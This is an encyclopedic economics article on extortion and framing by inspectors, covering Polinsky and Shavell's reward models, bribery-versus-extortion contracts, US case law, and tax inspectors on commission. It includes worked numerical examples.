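# Extortion and fabricated evidence by auditors and inspectors

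## What extortion and framing by inspectors are

Inspectors commit extortion when they take money by threatening to file a false report. The inspector may be a restaurant health officer, a tax auditor, a traffic police officer or an engineer who measures pollution. In all these jobs, an authority acts on the inspector's report and cannot easily check it. Economists call it framing when the victim refuses to pay and the inspector files the false report. Both practices are related to bribery, in which someone pays the inspector for a report more favorable than the truth.

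Research on corrupt inspectors has focused mostly on bribery. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, observed that most economic theory of corrupt supervision since the mid-1980s used models in which a threat of extortion had no effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, analyzed bribery, extortion and framing as parts of one problem. They said they knew of no systematic data on how common such corruption was.

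### One inspection, four outcomes

Suppose a city health department employs an inspector to check a restaurant, and the fine for a dirty kitchen is $10,000. The department sets the rules and collects the fines, but it learns about the kitchen only from the inspector's report. Economists often call the department the principal, the inspector the supervisor and the restaurant the agent.

If the inspector honestly reports what he found, the owner of a dirty kitchen pays $10,000 and the owner of a clean one pays nothing.

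If the kitchen is dirty, the owner can bribe a willing inspector to pass it. Any bribe between zero and $10,000 leaves both of them better off than an honest report would, at least when nobody rewards the inspector for reporting and nobody is looking for bribes. The amount depends on bargaining power, the share of the gain that each side can secure. In a numerical example from Polinsky and Shavell, the inspector secures 70 per cent, so the owner pays $7,000.

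If the same inspector visits a clean kitchen, he has nothing to overlook, but he can threaten to report mouse droppings. If the owner expects the department to believe him, she faces the same $10,000 fine as the guilty owner, and bargaining leads to the same $7,000 payment, which in this case is extortion. The inspector then truthfully reports a clean kitchen, so the extortion is hard to detect from the department's files.

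The owner may also refuse to pay the inspector. If he then reports the droppings, he has framed her, and she owes the full $10,000 for a violation that never happened. He can also frame her without asking for money first, if he gains something from the report itself.

An honest inspector can file the same false report by misreading a thermometer. This error and framing look alike to the department because both are false positives, meaning reported violations that do not exist. They differ in the inspector's intent, and so in what might change his behaviour, since better thermometers reduce errors but do not stop an inspector from lying.

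An inspector who has taken $7,000 to keep quiet could ask for more the next week, and an owner who foresees this might not pay at all. Polinsky and Shavell, using the example of a restaurant inspector, answer that he can hand over the evidence or agree never to gather any, and that he may want a reputation for keeping such bargains because it helps him get future bribes. They say that similar points apply to extortion. The reputation argument does seem to apply, but handing over the evidence looks less reassuring to an innocent owner, since an inspector who can fabricate evidence once can do it again.

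### Whom the false report helps, and who asked first

Economists and lawyers distinguish bribery from extortion in different ways. Khalil and colleagues call a payment a bribe if it is for a misreport that helps the inspected party, and extortion if the inspector obtains it by threatening a misreport that would hurt that party. Polinsky and Shavell's usage is nearly the same. They acknowledge that an inspector who demands money from a real violator could also be called an extortionist, but they reserve the term for demands made on the innocent.

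In *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, Mishra and Mookherjee count a threat to exaggerate a guilty firm's offence as extortion too. Firms in their model pollute by varying amounts, so an inspector can threaten to report twenty tonnes from a factory that released ten. They call the bribery case collusion.

Legal writers have more often distinguished bribery from extortion by who made the first move, so that an owner who offers money is bribing and an inspector who demands it is extorting. But according to Khalil and colleagues, Ian Ayres argued in 1997 that where corruption is endemic, the person who starts the conversation may well be the victim. An owner who knows what happens to restaurants that do not pay has no reason to wait for the demand. Khalil and colleagues cite Ayres and the legal historian James Lindgren on this debate but set it aside, because only the effect on the inspected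 party matters for their purposes.

Under American federal law, an official can commit extortion even if the payer makes the first approach. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), an FBI agent posing as a property developer sought a Georgia county commissioner's help with a rezoning and gave him $7,000 in cash. The agent started nearly all of their conversations. Justice Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, held that this could still be extortion "under color of official right", because a demand by the official is not an element of that offence. He relied on the common law, under which extortion by an official was roughly what people now call taking a bribe. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, had defined it as an officer's unlawful taking, by colour of his office, of money not due to him. That definition does not depend on whether the payer was innocent.

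Stevens drew much of this history from Lindgren, who holds that bribery and extortion by officials overlapped and who found an early New York case in which a court convicted one man of both. Lindgren has also argued that a single principle underlies these two crimes and blackmail, and that this is partly why people have found bribery and extortion by officials so hard to tell apart.

As a result, the word "extortion" in a court record can describe what an economist would call bribery. The New York City Department of Investigation (1999) announced the sentencing of a former clerk at the health department's tribunal who had pleaded guilty to extortion after taking $7,500 in bribes to help wipe out $27,000 in restaurant fines. In *United States v. Tillem* (1990), Judge Cardamone described health department employees convicted of extorting money or free meals from Manhattan restaurant owners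 as the price of passing inspection. Economists would call such a payment extortion only if the kitchen would have passed anyway, which a conviction for extortion does not by itself establish.

Bribery can also be confused with extortion. At the Hunts Point produce market in New York, wholesalers paid federal inspectors $50 a visit. Prosecutors said the money bought false downgrades, which let the wholesalers renegotiate the price they owed growers. Mark Alfisi, who worked for one wholesaler, said the inspectors were running an extortion scheme and he had paid only to get accurate inspections. The jury rejected his defence of economic coercion. On appeal, in *United States v. Alfisi* (2002), Judge Winter wrote that paying an official to do his job correctly is still bribery unless the coercion defence succeeds. He reasoned partly that, where officials exercise judgment, prosecutors who had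 to prove a decision wrong would lose many cases against people who had plainly bought one. Judge Sack dissented because he thought a payer acts corruptly only if he wants the official to do something the official should not do.

If Alfisi's story had been true, it would have been extortion in the economists' sense, and the majority's rule would still have left him to prove coercion. The economists' test is also hard to apply to this case, because the inspector himself could not specify at trial which of his downgrades were false. A false downgrade helped the wholesaler who paid for it and hurt the grower, so the same report was both a purchased favour to one and a frame-up of the other. Sorting cases by effect is the better way to predict how people will behave, because an owner responds to what she stands to lose. But it requires knowing the true state of the kitchen, which a witness to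 the payment usually does not know.

### Hiding evidence and inventing it

Authors who agree on what framing does to the victim differ on how an inspector does it. Mishra and Mookherjee describe inspectors who fabricate or exaggerate offences. Polinsky and Shavell do not specify a method and assume only that an innocent person is sometimes in circumstances where framing is possible. In Khalil and colleagues' model, the inspector finds evidence that a worker did the job properly and suppresses it, but does not invent any evidence.

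In the restaurant, that would mean an inspector who finds a complete log of refrigerator temperatures and reports that he found no records. He has not forged anything, but he still harms the owner if the department counts missing proof against her. If the department presumes innocence and requires positive evidence of a violation, leaving out the log does not harm her, and an inspector who wants to hurt her has to fabricate evidence.

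Which of these an inspector can do depends on the kind of evidence. Evidence is hard if people can hide it but not forge it, and soft if they can forge it. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a blood sample from a driver suspected of drinking. A police officer acting alone can ignore a tainted sample but cannot create one, so the evidence is hard for him. If he colludes with the driver, the two of them can easily substitute a clean sample for the tainted one, so the evidence is soft for them together.

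This asymmetry matters because the inspected party will help with one kind of forgery and not the other. A guilty driver will gladly supply the clean blood, but an innocent driver won't supply alcohol for a sample that will convict him. If every forgery required the inspected party's help, an inspector could forge evidence in return for a bribe but could frame someone only by hiding evidence. Real inspections may not always require that help. A laboratory tests a blood sample, but a claim to have seen droppings behind the stove may have only the inspector's word to support it.

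### Why extortion harms more than its victim

Polinsky and Shavell argue for controlling extortion because it damages society through what other people do once they know that obeying the rules will not protect them. The owner who pays $7,000 for nothing has an obvious grievance, but their argument does not rest on it. They count her payment as only a transfer, since the inspector gains what she loses.

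In these models, deterrence is the difference between what a person expects to pay after breaking a rule and after obeying it. Suppose offenders face an expected fine of $1,000. If innocent people expect to pay nothing, deterrence is $1,000. If they expect to pay $200, because an inspector might extort money from them or frame them, deterrence falls to $800. An owner who could save $900 by putting off a refrigerator repair would make the repair in the first case but put it off in the second.

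Honest mistakes by inspectors weaken deterrence in the same way. Polinsky and Shavell note that Ivan Png made an analogous point in 1986 about sanctions imposed by mistake.

Their fuller example includes both bribery and extortion. The fine is $10,000 and the chance of catching an offender is 11 per cent, so without corruption an offence costs $1,100 on average. With corruption, an offender who is caught pays a $7,000 bribe instead of the fine, and the expected cost drops to $770. An innocent person has a 3.3 per cent chance of being in a position where an inspector could frame her, and she then also pays $7,000, for an average cost of $231. Offending therefore costs only $539 more on average than staying innocent, so deterrence has fallen by more than half. Bribes account for $330 of the loss and extortion for $231.

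Let *p* be the chance of catching an offender, *f* the fine, *λ* the inspector's share of the gain, and *θ* the innocent person's risk as a fraction of the offender's. An offender expects to pay *pλf* and an innocent person *θpλf*, so deterrence, the difference between the two, is (1 − *θ*)*pλf*. As *θ* approaches one, innocent people and offenders face nearly the same risk, and deterrence disappears however large the fine.

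In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine cannot be raised to make up for bribery, because the best fine already equals everything an offender owns. Below that limit, a higher fine would increase deterrence. If bribes are half the fine, doubling the fine brings what offenders pay back to the original fine. It also doubles what innocent people pay to avoid being framed, but deterrence still rises on balance because inspectors catch the guilty more often than they can threaten the innocent.

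Khalil and colleagues argue that a bribe still punishes bad behaviour, though less than the full penalty would, whereas extortion punishes people who have done the right thing. Mishra and Mookherjee add that citizens who expect false accusations may under-report their incomes or commit large offences, since behaving better is unlikely to benefit them.

### Rewards

The figures above assume that an inspector who neither gains nor loses by framing someone will do it. Polinsky and Shavell make this assumption in their first model, which contains no rewards. Without it, the owner of the clean kitchen could refuse to pay if the inspector would gain nothing by reporting her. A threat is credible when the inspector would gain by carrying it out, and that gain usually comes from a reward.

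A reward here means whatever an inspector gains from reporting a violation. It may be a bonus, a commission on fines or a bounty, and Khalil and colleagues point out that it may also be a promotion or a good reputation. Authorities have good reason to offer rewards, because an inspector who would lose one by staying silent is less willing to take a bribe. The central problem of the subject is that he can also gain the reward by making a false accusation, which makes his threat to do so more credible.

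Mishra and Mookherjee cite tax farming, the practice of letting private collectors keep the taxes they gathered, as a historical warning. These collectors had little reason to let a taxpayer underpay, but a strong incentive to threaten to overstate his income and accuse him of evasion. By their account, medieval collectors often did this.

The question also arises for people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. This is because a developer or government may act on findings that few others can check, and a reputation for discovering dangers is a kind of reward.

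## How rewards for reported violations make false accusations pay

### The case for paying inspectors

If a city pays its restaurant inspector $3,000 for every violation he reports, he loses $3,000 by overlooking a dirty kitchen and will want a bribe of at least that much from the owner. If the city pays him the full $10,000 fine, the owner cannot bribe him, because she would have to offer more than the fine she is trying to avoid.

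Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that private people and firms investigate offences, catch and prosecute the offenders, and keep the whole fine. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, describe the plan as requiring an enforcer who lost his case to pay the defendant's legal costs. Landes and Posner add that England enforced its criminal law in much this way for centuries. Parliament and the towns paid bounties for convictions, the Crown split fines with whoever had brought the case, and there were no public prosecutors. England gradually gave up the system during the nineteenth century.

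The rule about legal costs gives innocent people some protection, but only against accusations that fail. An enforcer who forges convincing evidence wins his case and keeps the fine. Landes and Posner's basic model assumes that enforcers convict only real offenders, and their main objection was that these enforcers do too much enforcing. A government can save money on policing by setting a high fine and catching few people, but a firm that keeps the fines will try harder to catch offenders when the fine is high.

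Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied a public inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and found that a heavier penalty for corruption could increase pollution. Motta (2009), in *Ex-ante and Ex-post Corruption*, explains the logic using a tax inspector. An inspector who expects to take bribes works hard to find evidence, because he can sell his silence about it. If the penalty for taking bribes rises, evidence becomes less valuable to him, so he looks for less of it and taxpayers hide more income.

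A bonus for reporting does not have this flaw. In Motta's model, the inspector keeps a share *r* of the tax and fines that a detected evader owes. A bribe is possible only if the rest of that debt, the share 1 − *r*, exceeds the penalties the two expect to pay for bribery. When the inspector keeps everything, the rest is zero, and a bribe after the inspection never pays. But Motta also found that a bonus makes the inspector more diligent, which gives a taxpayer more reason to pay him not to inspect at all. Raising the bonus never works better against bribes of that kind than raising the penalty.

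Mookherjee and Png concluded that society should wipe out bribery. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion assumes fines have no upper limit and comes from an analysis that leaves out extortion and framing.

Paying inspectors per violation may also lead them to waste effort chasing the same offenders and to neglect work that earns them no credit, such as helping a colleague with a case. Polinsky and Shavell thought these drawbacks, together with framing and extortion, helped explain why governments made little use of rewards beyond better chances of promotion. Tax authorities may now be more willing to use them. Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2015), in *Optimal Performance Reward, Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, cite OECD figures from 2013 in which over three quarters of tax administrations had some flexibility to reward good performance. Bonuses could reach 48 per cent of basic salary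 in Finland and 100 per cent in Slovakia. But the effect on bribery depends on the size of the reward relative to what the evader stands to lose, and even a bonus worth a year's salary may be small next to the tax on a large hidden income.

### When a false report pays

Polinsky and Shavell's second model adds rewards, and penalties for corruption, to the one in which inspectors could frame people at no cost. Suppose the inspector is in a clean kitchen and is thinking of reporting droppings. Let *r* be the reward for a reported violation, *q* the chance that the authorities discover a frame, and *F* the fine for framing. If they discover it, he hands back the reward and pays *F*. If they do not, he keeps *r*. On average he gains (1 − *q*)*r* and loses *qF*, so framing pays when

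*r* > *qF* / (1 − *q*).

The largest safe reward is the fine for framing multiplied by the odds of discovery, *q*/(1 − *q*). If the fine is $10,000 and the chance of discovery is 6 per cent, an inspector who frames someone expects to lose $600 in fines. He would keep the reward 94 per cent of the time, so $638 is also worth about $600 to him and he gains nothing by lying, but a reward of $639 would make lying profitable. If the authorities discovered only 2 per cent of frames, the limit would fall to $204. They would have to discover half of them for a reward as large as the fine to be safe.

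In this model, the inspector's threats are not credible when the reward is below the limit, so both extortion and framing disappear. However, other economists have since modelled threats that work without any reward.

The limit also depends on how much the inspector has to lose, since he cannot pay a fine larger than his wealth. If an inspector has only $1,000 and a 6 per cent chance of being discovered, any reward above $64 makes a false accusation profitable on average. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that higher wages could help, because inspectors would lose more by being fired. But the government would have to raise taxes to pay those wages, which would do some economic damage.

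### What it takes to stop a bribe

Now suppose the kitchen is dirty. A bribe saves the owner the fine *f*, but the inspector gives up his reward *r*, so together they gain *f* − *r*. Against this they have to set the risk of getting caught. If *k* is the chance that the authorities discover a bribe, and *B* is the total of the two fines for it, they expect to lose *kB*. They will do the deal as long as *f* − *r* is greater than *kB*. To stop it, the government has to pay a reward of at least

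*r* = *f* − *kB*.

Suppose the fine for the kitchen is $10,000, and a bribe has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, in which case the kitchen and the inspector are each fined $10,000. Their expected fines for the bribe total $2,000, so this comes to $10,000 − $2,000, or $8,000.

A smaller reward still discourages the owner from breaking the rules because it makes bribes larger, even though she still pays one whenever the inspector catches her. Once caught, she expects to lose *λf* + (1 − *λ*)(*r* + *kB*), where *λ* is again the inspector's bargaining power. This counts both the bribe and the risk of a fine for paying it. If *λ* is 70 per cent, each extra dollar of reward costs her 30 cents.

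So the reward has to be at least $8,000 to stop bribery and at most $638 to prevent framing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that under the best policy, the minimum reward that stops bribery is never lower than the maximum that prevents framing. If it were lower, a reward between the two would prevent both kinds of corruption, and the government could save money by cutting its checks for frames until the two limits were equal. If the limits are equal under the best policy, one reward prevents all corruption. Otherwise, the government has to choose which kind to allow.

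### What an innocent person pays

Once the reward is high enough to make framing profitable, the innocent owner has to take the threat seriously. If she refuses to pay and the inspector frames her, she pays the fine *f*, but with probability *q* the authorities discover the framing and return her money. She will therefore pay the inspector at most (1 − *q*)*f*, her expected loss from refusing. He will accept no less than (1 − *q*)*r* − *qF*, his expected gain from framing her. Any payment between these amounts is acceptable to both, at least if nobody punishes extortion, and their bargaining power determines how large it is.

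The smallest payment the inspector will accept from the owner therefore depends on the reward. A higher reward makes a false report more profitable, so he demands more money not to file one. If the reward exceeds *f* + *qF*/(1 − *q*), the owner cannot offer enough, and the inspector files the false report.

### Two worked examples

Polinsky and Shavell calculate the best policy in two numerical examples, both with fines of $10,000 each for the offence, bribery and framing. In one, the inspector bargains strongly and often has the chance to frame people. In the other, he bargains weakly and seldom has that chance.

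| | Strong bargainer, frequent chances to frame | Weak bargainer, rare chances to frame |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's share of the gain | 70% | 30% |
| Innocent person's risk, as a share of an offender's | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of catching an offender | 12% | 11% |
| Chance of discovering a bribe | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of discovering a frame | 6% | 2% |
| Highest reward that prevents framing | $638 | $204 |
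| Lowest reward that stops bribery | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Best reward | $638 | $9,600 |
| Corruption that remains | Bribes of $7,546 | Extortion payments of $9,386 |

When the inspector is a strong bargainer, the best policy is to prevent framing and tolerate bribes. He will not take less than about $1,820 from a guilty owner, because he gives up a $638 reward and risks a $10,000 fine. The owner will pay up to $10,000. He gets his minimum plus 70 per cent of the difference between the two figures, so the bribe is $7,546.

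Deterrence rises to $935, from $539 when the government did nothing about corruption. More than half of the increase, $231, comes from the end of extortion, and the rest from costlier bribes and a slightly higher chance of catching offenders. Polinsky and Shavell also calculate social welfare, which is what offenders gain from their offences minus the harm they do and the cost of enforcement. Corruption had reduced it from −$98 to −$289, and the new policy raises it to −$175, recovering about three fifths of the loss.

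The best reward is either the highest one that doesn't make threats to frame credible or the lowest one that stops bribery. With the strong bargainer and everything else held fixed, a reward just above $638 makes every threat to frame credible. Innocent people start paying, and deterrence drops from $935 to $698. Raising the reward further increases bribes, which restores some deterrence, but only about 2.6 cents for each extra dollar. At $8,000, where bribery stops, deterrence is back up to $888. Above $8,000, the guilty already pay the full fine, so a bigger reward only increases what innocent people pay when they are extorted.

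The two policies are therefore close in this example, at $935 and $888, and a modest change in the numbers could reverse their order. They are far apart with the weak bargainer. If the government paid him only the $204 that prevents framing, he would sell his silence for about $3,289, and deterrence would be about $377. Paying him $9,600 raises deterrence to about $997, but roughly one innocent person in ninety then hands over $9,386, nearly as much as a guilty person pays. In the model, this matters only because it affects deterrence. Anyone who thinks it worse to punish an innocent person than to let off a guilty one would want a lower reward than the model's optimum.

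A government could avoid this choice by discovering more frames. To make the strong bargainer's $8,000 reward safe, it would have to discover 44 per cent of them instead of 6. Under the example's cost formula, that would raise spending on these checks from under $4 to almost $200 per person, which is more than the whole policy is worth. Polinsky and Shavell note that the two limits tend to meet where such checks are cheap. The cost of checking probably depends on what evidence remains after an inspection. A second visit can test a claim about a broken refrigerator, but not one about droppings that somebody has since swept up. Mishra and Mookherjee seek a solution in lower fines and a right of appeal.

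### Punishing framing but not extortion

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the fine for framing should be as high as possible and that the government should make no effort to catch extortion. They call the second conclusion surprising. They argue that an inspector can extort money from an owner only if he would profit from filing a false report, so if the law stops him from taking the owner's money, he files the report and collects the reward instead.

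An innocent owner pays the inspector with weak bargaining power $9,386 to avoid being framed, which would cost her $9,800 on average. Suppose the authorities start to discover 2 per cent of extortion payments and fine each party $10,000 each time. She still pays, but her expected cost rises to $9,666 because she risks a fine and the inspector demands more to cover his own risk. If the authorities discover 3 per cent, the inspector frames her instead of extorting her, and her expected cost rises to $9,800.

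Exempting the victim from fines would help her, but not enough to change the conclusion. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery and a fine on the inspector alone, she still expects to lose $9,526, because he passes part of his risk on to her.

A fine for framing has the opposite effect from a fine for extortion because it makes refusing to pay less dangerous for the victim. In this example, each extra dollar of expected fines for framing lowers the extortion payment by 70 cents, while each extra dollar of expected fines for extortion adds 70 cents to the victim's loss.

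Polinsky and Shavell concede that the result may fail under other assumptions, and they give two reasons.

One objection is that framing may take effort. An inspector might have to plant something or arrange to be alone with the evidence, and he might not bother if extortion became less profitable. This objection is strongest where rewards are modest. The weak bargainer makes $9,386 by extortion and would make $9,208 by framing, so ending extortion would reduce what he can earn from setting up a frame by only $178, which would hardly discourage him. If his reward were just above the $204 limit, framing would earn him almost nothing, while extortion would bring in about $2,940. Nearly all of his motive would then come from extortion, so punishing it could do a lot of good.

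Polinsky and Shavell's other reason is that a victim may not know which inspectors would carry out a threat to frame her. Suppose most would, but a minority would not, perhaps because they are more likely to get caught. The minority can bluff and collect the same payments. If the government suppressed extortion, the bluffers would do nothing, while the other inspectors would frame people instead. They suggest that innocent people could then be better off on the whole, especially if inspectors were already extracting nearly everything a victim would pay.

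Suppressing extortion seems to help victims only if they overestimate the danger of being framed, and not if they are merely uncertain about it. If the fine is $10,000, one inspector in five is bluffing, and nobody ever discovers a frame, an owner who knows these odds expects to lose $8,000 by refusing, so she pays at most $8,000. If extortion stops, four owners in five are framed and lose $10,000 each, so her expected loss is still $8,000. She is no better off, and she is worse off if she had been paying less. She gains only if she had overestimated the danger and was paying, for example, $9,500. That may well be common, since inspectors who live by threats have every reason to exaggerate the danger.

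Polinsky and Shavell also treat the discovery of extortion and the discovery of framing as separate activities, each with its own budget, so that they can ask how much to spend on each. This assumption is at least as doubtful, because in practice the evidence overlaps. An owner who records an inspector demanding money has evidence of extortion and also a defence if he later reports droppings. If investigating extortion makes frames easier to discover, it raises *q*, which is desirable up to a point in the model. A government could therefore follow the model's reasoning and still want victims to report demands for money.

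The model also assumes that the inspector knows who is innocent. *Does it matter who extorts*, a working paper from the Institute of Economic Growth in Delhi, drops this assumption. In its model, officers choose whether to become competent, and the incompetent ones cannot tell offenders from people who obey the law, so they may demand money from both. Extortion then affects how many officers become competent, as well as how much innocent people pay. The paper finds that more extortion does not always go with less compliance, and that the effect depends on whether competent or incompetent officers extort.

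### Tax inspectors on commission

Tax collection is more complicated because taxpayers owe different amounts. An inspector can under-report a rich person's income in return for a bribe or threaten to over-report a poor person's. According to Banerjee and Vaidya (2019), in *Anticorruption reforms, tax evasion, and the role of harassment*, inspectors can over-report income by refusing legitimate deductions or misreporting the taxpayer's circumstances. Hindriks, Keen and Muthoo (1999), in *Corruption, extortion and evasion*, found that evasion and corruption are unambiguously regressive under the schemes tax authorities usually use, meaning that they shift the burden from richer taxpayers to poorer ones.

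In a made-up example, a poor taxpayer owes $1,000 and a rich one owes $10,000, and an inspector can report either of them as poor or rich. His commission on the tax he reports is small enough to leave out of the calculation but large enough to make him willing to over-report. He reports any taxpayer who refuses to bribe him as rich, so the poor taxpayer faces the same $10,000 tax as the rich one. Either can save $9,000 by paying him to report them as poor. If he takes half of that saving, each pays $1,000 to the government and $4,500 to him, although the rich taxpayer legally owes ten times as much tax as the poor one.

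Hindriks and colleagues found that collecting a progressive tax without evasion or corruption may require paying inspectors a commission for reporting high incomes but not low ones, probably because the rich have more tax to hide and can offer bigger bribes. In the made-up case, the rich taxpayer would pay up to $9,000 for a false report, so ignoring any penalties for bribery, the inspector would need a commission of about $9,000 for a true one.

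He would also earn that commission if he reported the poor taxpayer as rich. By Polinsky and Shavell's rule, with a $10,000 fine for framing, the authorities would have to discover at least 47 per cent of such false reports to keep the commission from encouraging them. The commission would also use up most of the $10,000 that the rich taxpayer owes. Banerjee and Vaidya explain that in the model of Hindriks and colleagues, the government pays for commissions through a higher average tax rate, which creates a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. The IMF economists Abed and Gupta (2002) conclude in *Governance, Corruption, & Economic Performance* that honest tax collection has a cost.

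In principle the government could get the money back by selling the right to inspect, as in tax farming. But Mishra and Mookherjee argue that inspectors may not have enough money to pay in advance, and that if some are more corrupt than others, the corrupt ones will bid the most.

Hindriks and colleagues assume that inspecting a taxpayer takes the inspector no effort, so their model is of little use for assessing Mookherjee and Png's argument that rewards make inspectors work harder. Marjit, Mukherjee and Mukherjee (1999), in *Harassment, Corruption and Economic Policy*, found that harassment by tax officials has a regressive bias, as Hindriks and colleagues did. In their model, harassment need not reduce tax revenue directly, but it can change who decides to file a return, which may reduce revenue.

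Economists disagree more about whether extortion by tax inspectors increases evasion. Where taxpayers can appeal, Motta, following earlier work by Mookherjee, treats the threat of over-assessment as a lump-sum tax. Everybody pays it whether or not they hide income, so it does not affect their decision to hide any. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, the fine is already at its limit, so the inspector can threaten innocent people with it but cannot threaten guilty people with a larger one. An inspector who can exaggerate everyone's debts by the same amount weakens deterrence less than one who can only frame innocent people.

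Banerjee and Vaidya find that the threat of harassment can sometimes make anti-corruption reforms more effective. They study reforms that raise penalties for corruption without offering rewards, since civil service rules often prevent tax authorities from changing staff pay. Where inspectors harass taxpayers, a moderate reform can eliminate bribery and push evasion below the level expected with honest inspectors, although even tougher penalties may raise evasion again. Without harassment, a moderate reform increases evasion and leaves bribery in place, and only a large one works.

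## What inspectors can forge, hide or threaten

In the models so far, an inspector can file a false report against an innocent person. Many inspectors cannot do this, because they can hide evidence but not forge it. This limits the threats they can make and changes which rewards are dangerous.

### Why hard evidence removes the threat

Suppose a company sends an inspector to check whether an employee has been doing her job. He may find proof that she worked, proof that she shirked, or nothing conclusive. If nobody can forge proof, he can mislead the company only by hiding what he found and reporting an inconclusive result.

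The company may need to reward the inspector for reporting that a worker shirked, since a shirker would pay him to hide the proof. It has no reason to reward him for an inconclusive report, because if he has found nothing, that is the only report he can make, even if he is offered a bribe.

If an employee did her work and the inspector has proof of it, he can threaten to hide the proof unless she pays him. But he would earn nothing by reporting an inconclusive result, and he cannot collect the reward for catching a shirker because there is no proof that she shirked. She can therefore refuse to pay.

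Khalil and colleagues give this as the reason extortion got so little attention in the research that followed Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion between supervisors and workers. That research mostly used hard evidence. They mention one exception, a series of papers by Vafai, who assumed that an inspector would suffer a "prohibitive psychological or emotional cost" if he made a threat and then backed down.

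At the other extreme, the inspector can forge any evidence by himself. If nobody else checks on him, the company learns nothing from his reports and has no reason to employ him.

### An inspector who needs an accomplice

Khalil and colleagues study a case between these two, in which the inspector can hide evidence alone but needs the worker's help to forge it. Together they can forge it at no cost.

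The worker first decides whether to work or shirk, and her employer sees only what she produces. If she works, output is high with probability *π* and otherwise low. If she shirks, it is always low. High output proves that she worked, so the employer sends the inspector only when output is low. With probability *p* he learns whether she worked, and otherwise he finds nothing conclusive. The worker also knows what he has found, and the two can make a deal before he reports. The employer then pays each according to the report and cannot fine either. There is no court or outside auditor.

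If the inspector were honest, the employer would pay the worker for high output or for proof of work, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the employer pays her 100 for proof. A corrupt inspector who finds nothing conclusive can offer to help her forge proof in return for part of the 100.

The employer could prevent this deal by paying the inspector 100 for reporting "inconclusive", because the worker cannot offer him more than that. But the inspector would then earn 100 for "inconclusive" and nothing for "worked", so he would gain by hiding any proof of good work he found. He could also demand money from the worker for not hiding it.

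Paying the inspector 100 for "worked" as well would still leave an incentive to forge proof. He and the worker would together collect 200 for "worked" and only 100 for "inconclusive", so they would again gain 100 by forging it.

Let *w*₁ and *s*₁ be what the worker and the inspector earn when he reports "worked", and *w*₂ and *s*₂ what they earn when he reports "inconclusive". They have no reason to forge proof if the honest report pays them at least as much in total:

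*w*₂ + *s*₂ ≥ *w*₁ + *s*₁.

The inspector has no reason to hide proof if

*s*₁ ≥ *s*₂.

Both conditions can hold only if *w*₂ is at least as large as *w*₁, so to prevent both kinds of corruption, the employer has to pay the worker at least as much for an inconclusive result as for proof that she worked.

The cheapest contract that does this pays her 100 for either report and nothing if the inspector proves that she shirked. He earns 100 for proving that and nothing otherwise. But a shirker also collects 100 whenever he fails to catch her, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. A worker who does her job collects it when output is low, with probability 1 − *π*. The payment encourages work only if working makes her more likely to collect it, so *p* must be greater than *π*. Otherwise the employer does just as well without an inspector. An honest inspector would be of some use no matter how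 rarely he learned the truth.

### Why the best contract leaves room for bribes

Khalil and colleagues found that the employer can do better by allowing some bribery. The employer pays the worker 100 for a report of "worked" and nothing for "inconclusive", and pays the inspector nothing for either. The inspector no longer gains by hiding proof of work, so extortion disappears. But when he finds nothing conclusive, he and the worker forge the proof and split her 100. If they split it equally, she keeps 50.

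She therefore keeps 100 if the proof is real and 50 if they had to forge it, and a shirker never has real proof. The employer would like to pay her less when the result is inconclusive. Doing so openly would either invite bribes or give the inspector a reason to hide proof, but the bribe for forged proof has the same effect as lower pay.

The table compares four arrangements, using made-up figures. Half of those who work have low output, the inspector learns the truth 80 per cent of the time, and the worker does not mind risk. The table leaves out the worker's pay for high output.

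| | Honest inspector | No corruption allowed | Bribery allowed | Extortion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker keeps if there is proof she worked | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Worker keeps if the result is inconclusive | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Employer's average cost if she works | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Her average gain from working | 40 | 30 | 35 | 0 |

With the same spending, the employee gains 35 from working if the employer allows bribery and 30 if it prevents all corruption. If the employer pays the inspector 100 for reporting "inconclusive", she gains nothing, because he takes everything she could earn by having proof.

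A smaller reward for "inconclusive" also wastes money. If it is 60, the inspector and the worker together gain 40 whenever he reports "worked" instead, and she keeps half of that, 20, whether the proof is real or forged. The employer pays out 100 each time, although it could have had the same effect on her by paying her 20 for either report and the inspector nothing. Khalil and colleagues prove that any contract that leads to extortion costs more than one that prevents all corruption and gives the worker the same incentive. *Bribery versus extortion* (Khalil, Lawarree and Yun, 2010), the published version of the paper, concludes that it may be best to tolerate bribery but never extortion.

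An employer that tolerates bribery is better off when the inspector takes large bribes. If he can take the worker's whole 100, her gain from working rises to 40, as high as with an honest inspector, though the employer still pays 50 instead of 40. If the worker has all the bargaining power, she pays him almost nothing, her gain is back to 30, and the employer might as well prevent bribery.

Tirole had shown that in many settings an employer can prevent bribery by writing into the contract the payoffs that the worker and inspector would have ended up with after a bribe. Here that would mean paying the worker and the inspector 50 each for an inconclusive report. The inspector would then gain 50 by hiding proof that she worked, so preventing bribery this way would create a reason for extortion.

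The result also holds in a version where a worker who shirks can have high output by luck. The employer then also sends the inspector when output is high. If he finds nothing conclusive, the high output is still a sign that the worker didn't shirk, so the employer can pay her as if he had found proof, and nobody has a reason to pay a bribe. When output is low, the employer still does best to tolerate bribery.

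Khalil and colleagues mention, as a possible example, organisations that tolerate overly generous job appraisals. A manager who has little evidence about an employee may give her a good rating in return for favours, and any cheap way for the company to stop this may also reward managers for withholding praise.

The model applies less well to policing, because hiding evidence hurts only people who have to prove something, and motorists usually do not. Khalil and colleagues begin with an officer who falsely claims that a driver ran a red light, but the inspector in their model cannot invent an offence by himself. They recommend cameras for catching speeding drivers, which still makes sense because a recording makes it harder both to invent an offence and to hide one.

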